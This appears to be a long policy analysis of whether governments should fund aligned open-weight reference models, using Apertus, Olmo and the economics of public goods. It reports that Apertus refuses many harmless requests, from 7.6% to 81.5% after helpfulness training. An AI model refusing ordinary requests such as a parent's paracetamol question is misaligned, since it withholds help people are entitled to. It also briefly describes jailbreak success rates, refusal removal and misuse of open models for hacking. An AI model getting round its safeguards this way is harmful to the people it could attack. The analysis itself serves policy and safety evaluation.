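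Some public datasets record disagreement between countries. PRISM, which Kirk and colleagues released in 2024, contains the ratings of 1,500 people from 75 countries in about 8,000 conversations with 21 models. It averages 20 people per country, too few to show much about any region. Community Alignment, a 2025 dataset, has almost 200,000 comparisons from only five countries. Its developers found that people's preferences varied much more than the answers of 21 leading models did. Raters can't express a preference for involving a patient's family if every answer puts the patient's choice first, so the developers generated answers that differed in their values.

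The health team could do this on a small scale by writing 100 questions on which local families disagree, preparing several contrasting answers to each, and having 25 local people compare them. At Lambert's price of $1 to $10 per judgement, 2,500 comparisons would cost $2,500 to $25,000, more than the team would spend on copying everything else. The team would then need to decide how to handle split votes. Liu and colleagues' results suggest that training on the comparisons alone would push a 70% majority closer to unanimity, so for some questions it would be better to teach the assistant to describe both views and ask the son what his family usually does.

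## Whether an aligned reference model is a public good

If the health team published its 2,500 local judgements, every other developer in the region could use them for almost nothing. An aligned model's weights are just as easy to share. Economists call something a public good if one person's use doesn't leave less for others and it is hard to exclude people who don't pay. Markets tend to supply too few public goods, because people have little reason to pay for what they can get free. This is the basic argument for spending public money on an aligned model. The strength of the argument depends on how well such a model fits the definition, and on how much it would add to the models that companies already give away.

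### Weights and computer time

When the team downloads Apertus 8B, other developers can still download the same file, so any number of people can share the weights. But a working assistant also needs computer time, which people can't share in the same way because a chip that is busy answering one parent has less capacity for the next.

| | Does one person's use leave less for others? | Can the supplier keep non-payers out? | Kind of good |
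|---|---|---|---|
| Openly licensed weights or preference data | No | Hardly, once copies are in circulation | Close to a public good |
| The model behind a closed service | No | Yes, by refusing or closing an account | Close to a club good |
| Computer time to run either model | Yes | Yes | Private good |

A club good, such as a subscription television channel, isn't used up when more people use it, but its owner can cut off anyone who stops paying. Charging a fee for a reference model shuts out developers who would benefit from it by less than the fee, even though their use of the weights would leave nobody worse off.

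Open weights don't fit the definition perfectly either. Some licences impose conditions, and a team without the hardware to run a very large model has to rent it from a hosting company, even though the weights are free to download. Lambert (2026), in *Open-source AI without Jensen*, writes that hosts face little pressure to cut their margins on open models, because chips are scarce and OpenAI and Anthropic buy so much of the supply. Public spending on weights alone wouldn't fix that shortage. The shortage matters less to the health team, whose 8-billion-parameter assistant can run on a single GPU.

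### When the benefits cover the cost

The economist Paul Samuelson set out in 1954 how much of a public good a society should provide. For a single project that either happens or doesn't, his condition becomes:

```
fund the project if  Σ b_i ≥ C
```

Here b_i is the yearly benefit to user i, the sum runs over all users, and C is the yearly cost. For a private good such as an hour of chip time, one buyer has to value the hour at more than it costs. For a public good the benefits add up, because everyone uses the same weights. (If the question is how large the project should be, it should grow until the users' summed benefit from one more dollar of spending falls to a dollar.)

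In a hypothetical example, a public aligned model costs $100 million a year and 2,000 small developers use it:

| Situation | Gain per developer | Total gain | Gain minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few free alternatives | $80,000 | $160 million | +$60 million |
| Good free alternatives | $20,000 | $40 million | −$60 million |

In the first row the model is worth funding, although no single developer would pay more than a tiny part of the cost. In the second row it isn't worth funding, even if the model is just as good, because b_i measures what a developer gains over the best free option, and Qwen or gpt-oss already supplies $60,000 of the $80,000.

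This added gain is easy to overestimate. The health team's answers would cost only $176 from GLM-5.2, and a public teacher of similar size would cost about as much to run, so the team would save almost nothing on answers. It would save much more if the public model came with resources that free models lack, such as local judgements, which would otherwise cost the team up to $25,000, or a clinician-written test in the team's own language. Another general assistant that is strongest in English would hardly help the team.

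A public model could also insure developers against losing a model they rely on. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year that developers lose the use of Qwen, and that the loss would cost each of them $200,000. A substitute they could switch to immediately would then be worth $10,000 a year to each developer, or $20 million in total. That raises the second row's gain to $60 million, which is still less than the cost.

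These benefits are hard to measure, because developers have a reason to exaggerate them if somebody else will pay and to understate them if they expect to be charged. A single country may also gain too little to fund the project alone. A country with a tenth of the 2,000 developers would gain $16 million in the favourable case, so it wouldn't spend $100 million by itself, even though the project is worthwhile for the world. Ten such countries could each pay $10 million and gain more than they spent. *Rewiring Democracy Now* (Sanders and Schneier, 2026) argues for public AI but acknowledges this difficulty. A country that shares a model has to persuade its voters to pay for a global public good, when many people see AI as a matter of national sovereignty.

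### Benefits to people who bought nothing

Samuelson's sum of benefits should include everyone the model affects, and most of them aren't developers. A parent who gets sound advice about a fever benefits from the teacher model's caution without having heard of it. Left alone, developers will probably spend too little on making models cautious, because they pay for all the safety testing while their users suffer much of the harm when it fails. Lawsuits and lost reputation only partly correct this.

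In the example with good free alternatives, the benefits fall $40 million short of the cost, even including the insurance value. If each developer serves 10,000 people, the model would have to be worth another $2 a year to each of the 20 million users. Preventing one serious injury a year per 100,000 users would be enough if each injury is valued at $200,000. That seems possible for health assistants and unlikely for software that sorts invoices. The experiments on copying caution offer some support, since small student models became much harder to jailbreak, but the experiments measured harmful answers, not injuries. Many of those students also learned from teacher models that were already free.

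Researchers who study the model also benefit. Ai2's *Who gets to understand AI?* (2026) lists outside studies that used its fully open Olmo models. One group examined demographic bias in clinical applications, and another searched Olmo 3's training text to investigate how models reason about drug names. The health team could use both findings without using Olmo. Work like the drug-name study needs the training data, so the case for paying for a fully open model is stronger than the case for paying for another model released only as weights.

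### Misuse after someone removes the safeguards

Open release can also harm people who had no say in it. Anyone who downloads an aligned model can train away its refusals, and training on even a few harmless examples can remove them by accident. If someone asks the model for help with an attack, the publisher can't take back the downloaded weights, whereas the operator of a closed service can ban the customer.

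The strongest recent evidence on the scale of this harm concerns hacking. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos in April 2026, it warned that the consequences could be severe if such hacking abilities spread to careless or hostile users. In the October essay *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert judges that the open-weight GLM-5.3 has since reached Mythos's level, but he found little public evidence that much had changed more than a month after its release. The danger is still real, as the research group Epoch AI showed when it used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could steal files from the computer of anyone who visited it in Firefox.

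Lambert argues that there has been no disaster because finding a flaw is only one step in an attack. Most criminals run something like a business and don't abandon working methods for each new tool, and companies defending themselves usually have more resources than their attackers. But a month is a short time, and spies who used the model well would leave little public evidence. Lambert was nervous about the claim, and two weeks later he called a major hack using a popular Chinese open-weight model a matter of "when, not if". The evidence so far is stronger against a sudden catastrophe than against a steady rise in harm.

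A public model should be judged only by the benefits and misuse it adds. An 8-billion-parameter model that is good at health advice would give a hacker almost nothing that GLM-5.3 doesn't. The added risk is greater if the public model would be the first open one with a dangerous ability. If releasing it created a 1% yearly chance of an incident costing $1 billion, the expected harm would be $10 million a year, and the model would have to be worth $2.50 to each user instead of $2. Its developers could reduce the risk by leaving dangerous material out of the training data, so there is less to unlock. Publishing only refusals and preference pairs, without a model, is safer still. Somebody could reverse the labels and train a model to prefer the harmful answers, but there are already easier ways to make a harmful model.

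### Why companies release open models anyway

Companies have supplied nearly every open model that small developers use, even though public goods theory predicts that companies won't supply much of a public good. They do it because they earn money or influence from something else.

Nvidia has the clearest reason to give models away. Chips and models are complements, meaning that people want more of one when the other gets cheaper. When Nvidia released Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, which companies may modify and use for free, its chief executive Jensen Huang said that free AI means more demand for chips, according to International Business Times' *Nvidia Unveils New Open-Source AI Model* (2026). Lambert adds a defensive motive, which is that if a few large laboratories come to dominate AI, they can design their own chips and cut into Nvidia's profits, so Nvidia gains from having many smaller customers.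 Nvidia also sells desktop machines for running open models. Delgado's *NVIDIA Local AI Systems Give America Private, Secure Access to Open Source* (2026) promotes these machines as a safe and economical way to use the models.

Other companies release models because they want people to adopt them. A developer who builds on Qwen may later rent computing power from Alibaba, and a popular open model attracts researchers who want their work to be seen. A non-profit institute such as Ai2 releases models because its purpose is open science, though it depends on donors and on partners that supply computing power.

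None of these motives gives a company much reason to align the model well. Nvidia sells the same number of chips whether or not an assistant recognises an emergency in a regional language. A chip company with so many business customers has some reason to avoid scandal, but Nvidia's open models were still among the worst in Gray Swan's tests of cheating. Private suppliers may therefore release free models that are very capable but have too little of the caution a reference model is meant to provide.

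Companies can also change their minds about open-sourcing their work. Nvidia reportedly promised to open-source the core of LeptonAI, a start-up it bought in April 2025, and then dropped the plan. Yangqing Jia, who created the AI software Caffe, left Nvidia as a result (Open Source For You's *Caffe Creator Quits NVIDIA Over Open Source Dispute*).

### After Jensen Huang's resignation

A larger test of private support began on 12 November 2026, when NVIDIA announced that Huang had resigned as chief executive and board member with immediate effect and that its finance chief, Colette Kress, would run the company for the time being. The resignation is certain, since the company announced it, but later reports make his position less clear. EconoTimes' *Nvidia CEO Huang Calls for Support of Open-Source AI Models* still called him CEO when he spoke to members of the House on 1 December, and Digital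 Journal's *Between hearings, Huang makes return to Nvidia stage* (2026) reported that he was presenting for the company again. EconoTimes may have used an outdated title.

Huang had been the best-connected American defender of open models. In July he told Axios that American companies should "absolutely" be allowed to use Chinese models, while OpenAI and Anthropic, both Nvidia customers, were lobbying to keep them out. He also funded much of the field. Slashdot's *Jensen Huang's Fall Hits 'Open' Models In Boost to Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026), quoting a Financial Times report, lists four deals pending when he left: investments in Thinking Machines and Groq, a possible partnership with Reflection AI, and the $12.9 billion purchase of Hugging Face. Elon Musk wrote that many of Nvidia's deals were handshake agreements with Huang and that some would now be lost. Lambert expects the funding to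 "very likely dry up".

On the 17 November earnings call, however, Kress restated Nvidia's commitment to open models and to the Hugging Face purchase, according to IT168's *英伟达最新表态：黄仁勋辞职后，开源AI的策略不变* (2026). Two weeks later, Nvidia announced several open models and said the first Nemotron 4 model would follow in early 2027. Those projects must have started under Huang, so they are weak evidence about his successor. Nvidia's commercial reasons for supporting open models haven't changed, but it had been more generous than those reasons required, and that extra support is most at risk.

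The health team would notice the change only later, if fewer companies released good new models. The insurance value in the example is meant to reflect the yearly chance of this happening, and November's events are a reason to set it above zero.

### Ways to pay for shared alignment

Governments could support small developers without building a whole model. The five main options pay for different things:

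| Remedy | What the health team would get | Who bears the cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A public model | Weights, and ideally data and tests | Taxpayers | Expensive, and it may not be good |
| Public purchase of answers and preference data | Text it can use with any student | Taxpayers | Data ages and can't answer new questions |
| A legal safe harbour for safety distillation | Permission to copy a closed model's caution | Mostly the laboratories | Hard to define, and a provider can still hide the reasoning |
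| Licensed access | Permission in return for a fee | The users | Shuts out teams that can't pay |
| Prizes | Whatever the winner publishes | Taxpayers, if someone succeeds | Entrants need money first and may train for the test |

A public model offers the most, but money may not be enough to make a good one. Lambert quotes Dylan Patel, who runs the research firm SemiAnalysis, as saying that the shortage is of talent. Patel points out that Google DeepMind, Meta and the makers of Grok have all at times fallen behind Chinese laboratories despite spending more. This is a serious objection to a public model that has to compete at the frontier, but a weaker one to a reference model, because small student models often learn caution well from a mid-sized teacher. Somebody would also have to maintain the model for years. Schlag told Sanders and Schneier that much of this work produces no publications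 and doesn't help academics get tenure.

Buying data is far cheaper. A million answers of 800 tokens, each with 3,000 tokens of reasoning, would cost $190,000 to generate at $50 per million tokens. The seller would charge much more than that for the right to publish them, particularly the reasoning. A million human comparisons would cost $1 million to $10 million at Lambert's prices, and more for medical questions in small languages. If the whole programme cost $10 million a year, it would pass Samuelson's test if each of the 2,000 developers gained just $5,000 more a year from it. A government could also buy from several laboratories so no one company's values dominated the collection. The programme would have to replace some of the data each year, and it couldn't supply comparisons of a particular student model's own mistakes.

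A safe harbour, which protects people from legal claims as long as they stay within set limits, could let anyone train on a closed model's refusals, emergency advice and explanations of why a request is dangerous, whatever the provider's terms prohibit. But good emergency advice also demonstrates medical skill, and a large competitor could use the exemption to collect valuable answers. Lawmakers could limit the exemption to a published list of prompts and a maximum number of answers, and require developers to publish what they collect. Providers could then recognise the permitted requests. The exemption would still cover only text that the provider chooses to show, so on its own it might give developers refusals without the reasoning behind them.

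Licensed access protects the laboratories' income best. But if a licence costs $30,000, a team that would gain $20,000 from using the model won't buy one, although giving it access would cost the laboratory little unless the team took its customers. A low fee for small developers would exclude fewer of these teams.

Prizes put the risk of failure on the entrants, which is attractive when nobody knows who has the talent. A sponsor could offer $5 million for an openly licensed 8-billion-parameter model that passes hidden safety tests in 20 languages. The tests would have to stay hidden because, in Lambert's view, even the best open models are tuned a little towards public benchmarks. A six-person team would still need to borrow the money to compete.

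Public data and tests look like the best thing to fund first for small developers. They are cheap enough to be worthwhile even if the added gain is modest, they work with any model family, and a later public model would need them anyway. A safe harbour would complement them at little public expense. The case for a whole public model depends more on its insurance value and its benefits to patients and researchers, which are harder to estimate.

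### What a ban on distillation protects

Laboratories' contracts already forbid most copying, and governments could add stronger bans. Once a model exists, a small team could learn from it at almost no cost, so preventing this is wasteful. But if anyone can copy a model the day it appears, laboratories may invest less in the next one. Patent law handles the same trade-off by granting inventors a temporary monopoly.

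How much investment a ban on copying protects depends on who would copy. Suppose a laboratory is considering alignment work that would cost $50 million and bring in $60 million of extra revenue. If large rivals copied the results and took $20 million of that revenue, the work would lose money. If only small developers copied them and took $2 million, the laboratory would still go ahead, so banning them from copying would not protect any investment.

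Widespread copying through distillation has not stopped laboratories from investing so far, and Lambert describes closed laboratories such as Anthropic as looking like "some of the greatest businesses ever assembled". They might have invested even more without the copying, but nobody can observe that. The argument for a ban on copying is weakest for safety behaviour, because a laboratory has to make its own product refuse dangerous requests whether or not others copy the refusals. It is stronger for expensive skills such as programming. A ban could also expire, for example by letting anyone train on a model's answers a year after its release. Small developers rarely need to train on the newest model's answers, and a model probably earns most of its revenue in its first year.

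### Whether public money would drive out private releases

Opponents of a public model may argue that it would crowd out private ones. If a government gives away an aligned model, companies may stop releasing theirs, and taxpayers would then pay for something that used to be free. Suppose a public model costs $100 million and brings developers $160 million in benefits. If it also leads a company to withdraw a model whose loss costs developers $70 million, the net benefit falls to $90 million, which is less than the public model cost.

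The risk depends on why each company releases models. Nvidia would have no reason to stop, since a free public model also needs chips. Alibaba might lose some cloud customers but would still have most of its reasons to release models. Start-ups and institutes that depend on making open models, such as Thinking Machines and Ai2, are more exposed because they would compete with the public project for users, staff and, in Ai2's case, grants. If Patel is right that talent is the bottleneck, a public project that hired 20 researchers from other open laboratories might just move their work and add little.

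Free private models have also crowded out public model training. Sanders and Schneier report that Singapore's public SEA-LION project trained its first models from scratch but now mostly fine-tunes free models from Google and Alibaba. This saved public money but made the project depend on companies that don't disclose their training data.

A government can avoid most of the problem by paying for what companies leave out. Companies are unlikely to withdraw an open model because a health ministry has published 100,000 clinician-checked judgements in a regional language. Alibaba and Nvidia could also train on those judgements, and the next free model the health team downloads might then already give correct advice about when to call an ambulance.

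## Publicly funded models and how they measure up

Several public institutions already pay for open models. For a small developer who wants to copy a model's conduct, five tests matter more than its benchmark scores:

1. The licence lets anyone train other models on its answers and judgements.
2. Its behaviour is good enough to copy, in the languages where people will use the copies.
3. Its developers update it regularly, because people find new jailbreaks and medical advice changes.
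4. They publish evidence about how it behaves, including its failures, and outsiders can check that evidence.
5. The people who choose its norms have a legitimate claim to do so, and others can see and contest their choices.

Apertus is the best model to start with, because public institutions built it and published nearly everything about it.

### Who paid for Apertus

Two Swiss federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, released Apertus with the national supercomputing centre, CSCS, in September 2025. It came in two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. According to EPFL's *Apertus*, CSCS contributed more than 10 million GPU hours on its Alps supercomputer, some of which went to research on other models. The ETH Board, which oversees the federal universities, also provided funding, and partners such as the telecoms company Swisscom contributed too.

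Sanders and Schneier report that the final training run for Apertus took 6 million GPU hours and the whole project perhaps 10 million. At commercial prices of $6 to $10 an hour, the computing was worth $36 million to $100 million. About 20 researchers worked mainly on Apertus for six months, and about 80 others spent less time on it.

The second version cost a similar amount. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes how the project trained both models further so that they can take in images and sound, read much longer texts and reason before answering. CSCS allocated 9 million GPU hours, worth $54 million to $90 million at the same prices, but the main training runs used only about 2 million. The difference isn't necessarily waste, since Ai2 estimates that exploratory work can take up 82% of a training effort.

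Apertus easily passes the licence test. Both versions use Apache 2.0, and Xu and colleagues expressly invite institutions to distil the models. But the download page has an acceptable-use policy for users to accept, which a developer should read before training a student model.

Apertus has a decent record of updates, though they come slowly. The team had aimed to release version 1.5 in spring 2026, and its technical report appeared in October. Apertus Mini, a set of 16 compact models, came out in between. *Apertus LLM Family Expansion via Distillation and Quantization* (2026) explains that the developers trained small models on the probabilities produced by a larger Apertus model, then compressed them by storing each weight with fewer bits.

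Version 1.5 was trained from version 1.0's weights and has the same architecture. The health team could therefore try to transfer its fine-tuning of version 1.0 by adding the resulting weight changes to version 1.5. The team would have to account for version 1.5's larger vocabulary. The 8-billion-parameter model has also trained on another 4 trillion tokens since version 1.0, which may have changed the weights too much for this to work well.

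### Whose models taught Apertus

The project's norms come from the Swiss AI Charter, whose eleven articles cover matters such as personal autonomy and sustainability. For version 1.0, the developers asked Apertus about controversial issues, had another model score how well each answer followed the charter, and rewarded high scores. Schlag describes the scoring models as a diverse group of open-weight models, but Sanders and Schneier name only one for this step, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B.

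Version 1.5 relied on outside models at almost every stage:

| Stage | Approximate size | Who supplied the answers or judgements |
|---|---|---|
| Example answers | 3.7 million | Public datasets, with new reasoning from Kimi, Qwen, Gemma and MiniMax models |
| Safety examples (part of the above) | 16,000 | Mostly OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-safeguard, with Qwen3 235B checking |
| Stored preference pairs (70B only) | 246,000 | 24 open-weight models, with Qwen3 235B as judge |
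| Preferences collected during training | 243,000 prompts | Apertus's own answers, with Qwen3.6 27B as judge |
| Charter training (8B only) | 8,354 prompts | Apertus's own answers, with written feedback from Qwen3.6 27B |

Alibaba's Qwen models generated 76% of the preferred answers in the stored pairs, and Mistral's models generated 20%. The effective number of developers, by the measure used earlier for derivatives, is 1.6. The judge, a Qwen model, had generated 22% of the preferred answers, and Xu and colleagues can't rule out that it favoured its own answers.

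The EuroLLM models generated only 2.5% of the preferred answers but 40% of the rejected ones, so their outputs helped train another European open model mostly as examples of what to avoid.

A developer who chooses Apertus to avoid depending on Alibaba would still be building on Alibaba's models indirectly. This is a weaker dependence than subscribing to a closed service, because nobody can withdraw a judge model that the project has already downloaded. Almost all the named teacher models also have open weights. One possible exception is Google's closed Gemini model, which may have written the reasoning in an audio dataset called AudioMCQ GeminiCoT, judging by the dataset's name.

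Some of this inheritance may be invisible. Apertus 1.5 sometimes claims that another company made it, particularly in less widely used languages, which version 1.0 did not do. Xu and colleagues checked their post-training data and found no other company's identity in it. They suspect the claims come from text by other models in the web data, or from traits hidden in the borrowed reasoning, as in the experiments on subliminal learning. If a model can pick up a false identity this way, it might also pick up a teacher model's norms, which would be much harder to notice.

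### What the charter training changed

In the charter stage of version 1.5, Apertus answers a prompt about a value-laden safety question. The Qwen judge reads the answer alongside the charter and writes advice on how to follow the charter more closely. A copy of Apertus that sees this advice then teaches the model that doesn't, as in the self-teaching method OPSA, but with the advice in place of the safety prompt.

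The stage raised the 8-billion-parameter model's score on a charter benchmark from 56.8 to 66.7. But the previous stage had already raised it from 34.3 to 56.8, using a judge that rated answers only for helpfulness and was not given the charter. The benchmark probably measures general answer quality as well as Swiss norms, so a high score is modest evidence that the norms took hold.

The project could also have done without the outside judge here. When Apertus criticised its own answers, it won 73.2% of comparisons on following the charter, against 67.4% with Qwen's feedback. The developers chose Qwen because self-criticism lowered mathematics performance by about 3%. A health team would probably choose self-criticism.

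The developers dropped charter training for the 70-billion-parameter model after its mathematics scores fell. They later traced the fall to a mistake in the tokenizer settings. The larger model's charter score is still higher than the smaller one's, at 72.2, which is another reason to doubt that the score mainly reflects the charter.

### Whether its behaviour is good enough to copy

Apertus's developers tested their models and several others on HarmBench, using direct harmful requests and human-written jailbreaks. They also used BBQ, a test of social stereotypes on which higher scores are better.

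| Model | Harmful requests that succeeded | BBQ score |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.0 8B | 35.2% | 65.2 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 26.5% | 67.6 |
| Apertus 1.5 70B | 29.1% | 80.5 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 21.0% | 73.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 39.2% | 72.0 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 1.6% | 75.3 |

Only 1.3% of direct harmful requests to Apertus 1.5 8B succeeded, but 31.5% of jailbreaks did. Llama did worse overall. Qwen3.5 9B, a free model of similar size, did so much better that a developer who wants to copy a model's resistance to jailbreaks has little reason to choose Apertus.

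Xu and colleagues write that the main protection against malicious use of Apertus is its limited capability, not its alignment. That may be an acceptable reason to release a model, but it is a poor reason to use one as a teacher, because a student built on a more capable base model would not inherit the limitation.

Apertus also refuses too much. On a set of mostly harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones, the smaller model refused 3.6% after it had learned from example answers and 81.5% in its released version. Some of those requests deserve a refusal, so the change is more informative than the final figure. Nearly all of the increase came from the stage that rewarded helpfulness, which raised the rate from 7.6% to 79.0%. About a tenth of the stored prompts concerned safety, and the judge presumably scored refusals higher on those. A student model that learned this behaviour might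 refuse to tell a parent how much paracetamol is too much.

Apertus 1.5 8B is also a weak source of facts. On a test of short factual questions, it answered 71.5% incorrectly and 15.2% correctly, and declined the rest. It declined 87.1% of questions about things that don't exist, up from 27.0% for version 1.0. The health team could use it as a reference for declining such questions, but should get its medical facts elsewhere.

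The project's manual tests are most relevant to the health team. Testers asked questions that treated harmful health advice as sound, in English, German, French, Italian and Serbian written in Cyrillic. The models consistently pointed out the danger in every language except Serbian, which the project had chosen to represent less widely used languages. This failure is especially serious for a regional-language health assistant. The developers released the models anyway because other common open-weight models did worse.

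Apertus has an advantage in some small languages. The developers added 5,000 translation examples for each variety of Romansh, a Swiss national language. In blind ratings out of 100, its translations from German into the Sursilvan variety scored 77.1, up from 51.8 for version 1.0. EuroLLM 22B scored 3.5 and a Mistral model scored zero. The raters came from the authors and their professional contacts, but bias is unlikely to explain such a large difference. The result also supports the earlier argument that public money does the most good where companies have left a gap.

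### How much outsiders have checked

The Apertus project has published far more evidence about its models than is available for most others. It has released its training data, its intermediate versions and unflattering results such as those above. Before release, it gave three outside organisations access to the models, including versions with their refusals removed. Orange Cyberdefense Switzerland looked at hacking, the Cyber-Defence Campus at overall risk, and the Spiez Laboratory at chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

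These checks are not fully independent. The second and third organisations belong to the Swiss defence ministry, and the public can read their findings only in the project's summaries. The project keeps the detailed criteria private because they could help attackers, and offers its internal review on request. Orange Cyberdefense reportedly found Apertus significantly less useful for hacking than other common open-weight models. All three organisations mainly assessed whether the model was too dangerous to release, rather than whether it was worth copying.

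The project's collection of judged answers may be its most useful publication for small developers. The 24 models in the pool each answered about 260,000 prompts, producing 6.2 million answers scored for truthfulness, helpfulness, honesty and following instructions. The health team could have its own judge score the existing answers to the safety prompts against the team's norms, then build new preference pairs without generating new answers.

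### Olmo and the OMAI project

Ai2's Olmo is the main American candidate, though it is only partly publicly funded. Ai2's *Open by design* (2026) describes a $152 million award for Open Multimodal AI Infrastructure to Accelerate Science (OMAI). Nvidia contributed $77 million, and the remaining $75 million came from the National Science Foundation, the US government's science agency. A cluster of Nvidia B300 systems bought with the award was running by May 2026.

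Olmo does well on the licence and published evidence. Researchers have used its open training data to find problems that also affect other models. In one study that Ai2 cites, Arb Research and several universities showed that paraphrased copies of test questions in the training data can make progress look greater than it is.

The case for Olmo as a reference model is weaker on behaviour. Olmo 3 7B resisted HarmBench attacks somewhat better than Apertus but far less well than Qwen3.5. Since Olmo learned from DeepSeek, Qwen and GPT models, developers who copy it also indirectly copy other laboratories' models.

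OMAI's purpose is science, and the results Ai2 lists from the project's first months are about video understanding, pointing at objects in images, a more efficient architecture and search agents. All of these could help researchers, but none improves how a small developer's model refuses requests or gives emergency advice. An alignment programme would need its own goals and probably its own budget.

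Continuity also depends on a few people, and a publicly funded project can buy a cluster faster than it can replace them. Iz Beltagy, who now leads research on the Olmo team, was a member of the original team and returned after time away from Ai2.

### SEA-LION, the European projects and Current AI

Singapore's SEA-LION shows how hard these projects are to classify. Schlag lists it as fully open, even though its developers now mostly fine-tune Google's and Alibaba's models. It might still be a good teacher for Southeast Asian languages, but outsiders can't trace where its behaviour came from, and parts of it may carry the original models' licence terms. Sanders and Schneier report that an upcoming version will build on Apertus, which would make its origins much easier to trace.

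Schlag also puts OpenEuroLLM, a European project, in the fully open group. Full openness would satisfy the licence test and part of the evidence test, but it doesn't show whether a model behaves well or who chose its norms. Spain's ALIA, which the Barcelona Supercomputing Center trained for the country's official languages, shows that updates can be slow. It had a poor reception in January 2025, and a version that followed instructions better didn't come out until December.

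Current AI, a partnership that began at the 2025 AI summit in Paris, has by far the largest headline funding figure. According to EPFL's *Apertus becomes the foundation model of Current AI’s new chatbot*, it is "mobilizing" $2.5 billion over five years, which is the amount it hopes to bring together rather than the amount it has spent. Its first product is Alpha Chat, an experimental chatbot that contributors built on Apertus in seven weeks.

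Current AI chose Apertus after comparing open-weight models on data provenance, openness, governance and multilingual ability. Safety was not one of the criteria, which is understandable for a prototype, but a funder of Current AI's size could help small developers a lot by paying for the alignment work that Apertus lacks.

### Teachers or assistants

People mostly use Apertus as an assistant or as a base for further training. EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* (2026) gives three examples:

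- The canton of Ticino runs an internal translation service on it, so that sensitive documents don't go to a commercial provider.
- Bajour, a news site in Basel, uses it to prepare local political news and search years of parliamentary transcripts.
- EPFL researchers used it as one of the base models for MeditronFO, an open framework for building medical models.

By April 2026 people had downloaded Apertus more than 2.2 million times, compared with 152 million downloads for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct alone. None of the documented uses involves an outside developer training its own model on Apertus's answers. The only clear case of Apertus serving as a teacher model is Apertus Mini, which belongs to the same model family and is mainly meant to make small models efficient.

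Olmo's record is only slightly better. Researchers have used a pair of small OLMo 2 models to steer Llama while it ran, and others have reused Ai2's preference data. Apertus's developers also took their prompts from that data, but discarded the answers and preference labels and used newer open-weight models to write the replies. The prompts seem to have stayed useful longer than the judgements, which suggests a public programme should expect to replace its answers fairly often.

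Small developers may still be learning from these models, since they rarely document which models they learn from and a permissive licence doesn't require them to. But so far, the case for Apertus as a reference aligned model rests on what its licence permits, not on documented cases of people copying its behaviour.

### Who should choose a public model's norms

One objection to any public model is that the government funding it may control its output. A minister could press the model's developers to change its answers about a scandal or a border dispute, and every developer who copied the model would spread the change.

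Apertus's scientists have dealt with this by staying largely independent of Swiss political institutions. They also tested version 1.5 on disputed territories and report very little partiality. But independence from politicians also means voters can't correct the scientists. The Apertus team drafted the charter itself, then surveyed about 140 Swiss residents and found average agreement of 97% with its principles.

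That survey is weak support for a document that shapes a model people use in many countries. Almost everyone agrees with privacy or personal autonomy in the abstract, but people disagree when principles conflict, as when a family wants to keep a diagnosis from a dying mother. The Swiss AI Initiative, the wider programme behind Apertus, says it plans a broader democratic process. The initiative would learn more by asking people to choose between responses to such cases than by asking whether they support the principles.

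Sanders and Schneier want public AI to accept political oversight like that of a public water company. It seems safer for a body with some distance from both ministers and developers to set the norms, provided that it publishes its reasons. Whoever sets them, a public model's norms are already easier to contest than those of a closed laboratory that lets others reuse its written principles but keeps its training data secret.

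The second objection is national bias. Sanders and Schneier say the team sums up Swiss civic traditions as direct democracy, privacy and collective decision-making, and another country might want a different list. The charter's article on personal autonomy could easily lead Apertus to tell the son the same thing an American model would.

Open weights and a published recipe are a partial answer, because anyone who dislikes a principle can change the charter and repeat the training. The charter stage took two hours on 128 chips, or 256 GPU hours. At $6 to $10 an hour, the health team could rerun it with its own principles for about $1,500 to $2,600, plus the cost of testing the result. The effect would probably be small, because Xu and colleagues deliberately kept the stage too short to change the model much. If Qwen is still the judge, the feedback will also depend on how Qwen applies the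 local principles, as it did with the Swiss ones. Local people could check a sample of that feedback, or the team could use several judges from different developers.

The third objection is that public models are renewed too slowly, since a year between versions is a long time to wait for a jailbreak fix. But a public project could release new base models, which are expensive, every year or two and publish new safety examples, tests and charter training, which are cheaper, every month or two. Developers who build on Qwen or Llama could also use the new text without changing models.

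That routine work needs funding, and grants for research computing may not cover it. When Apertus came out, Public AI's *With love, from Switzerland* (2025) announced more than 115,000 GPU hours to run the model for the public in September alone, donated by partners including Amazon and the national computing centres of Switzerland and Australia. Donations on that scale are hard to plan around. A cooperative called the Swiss Public Inference Utility now works alongside the Swiss AI Initiative to make the project last. If the cooperative had a small permanent alignment staff, they could start by fixing Apertus's failure to challenge harmful health advice in Serbian.
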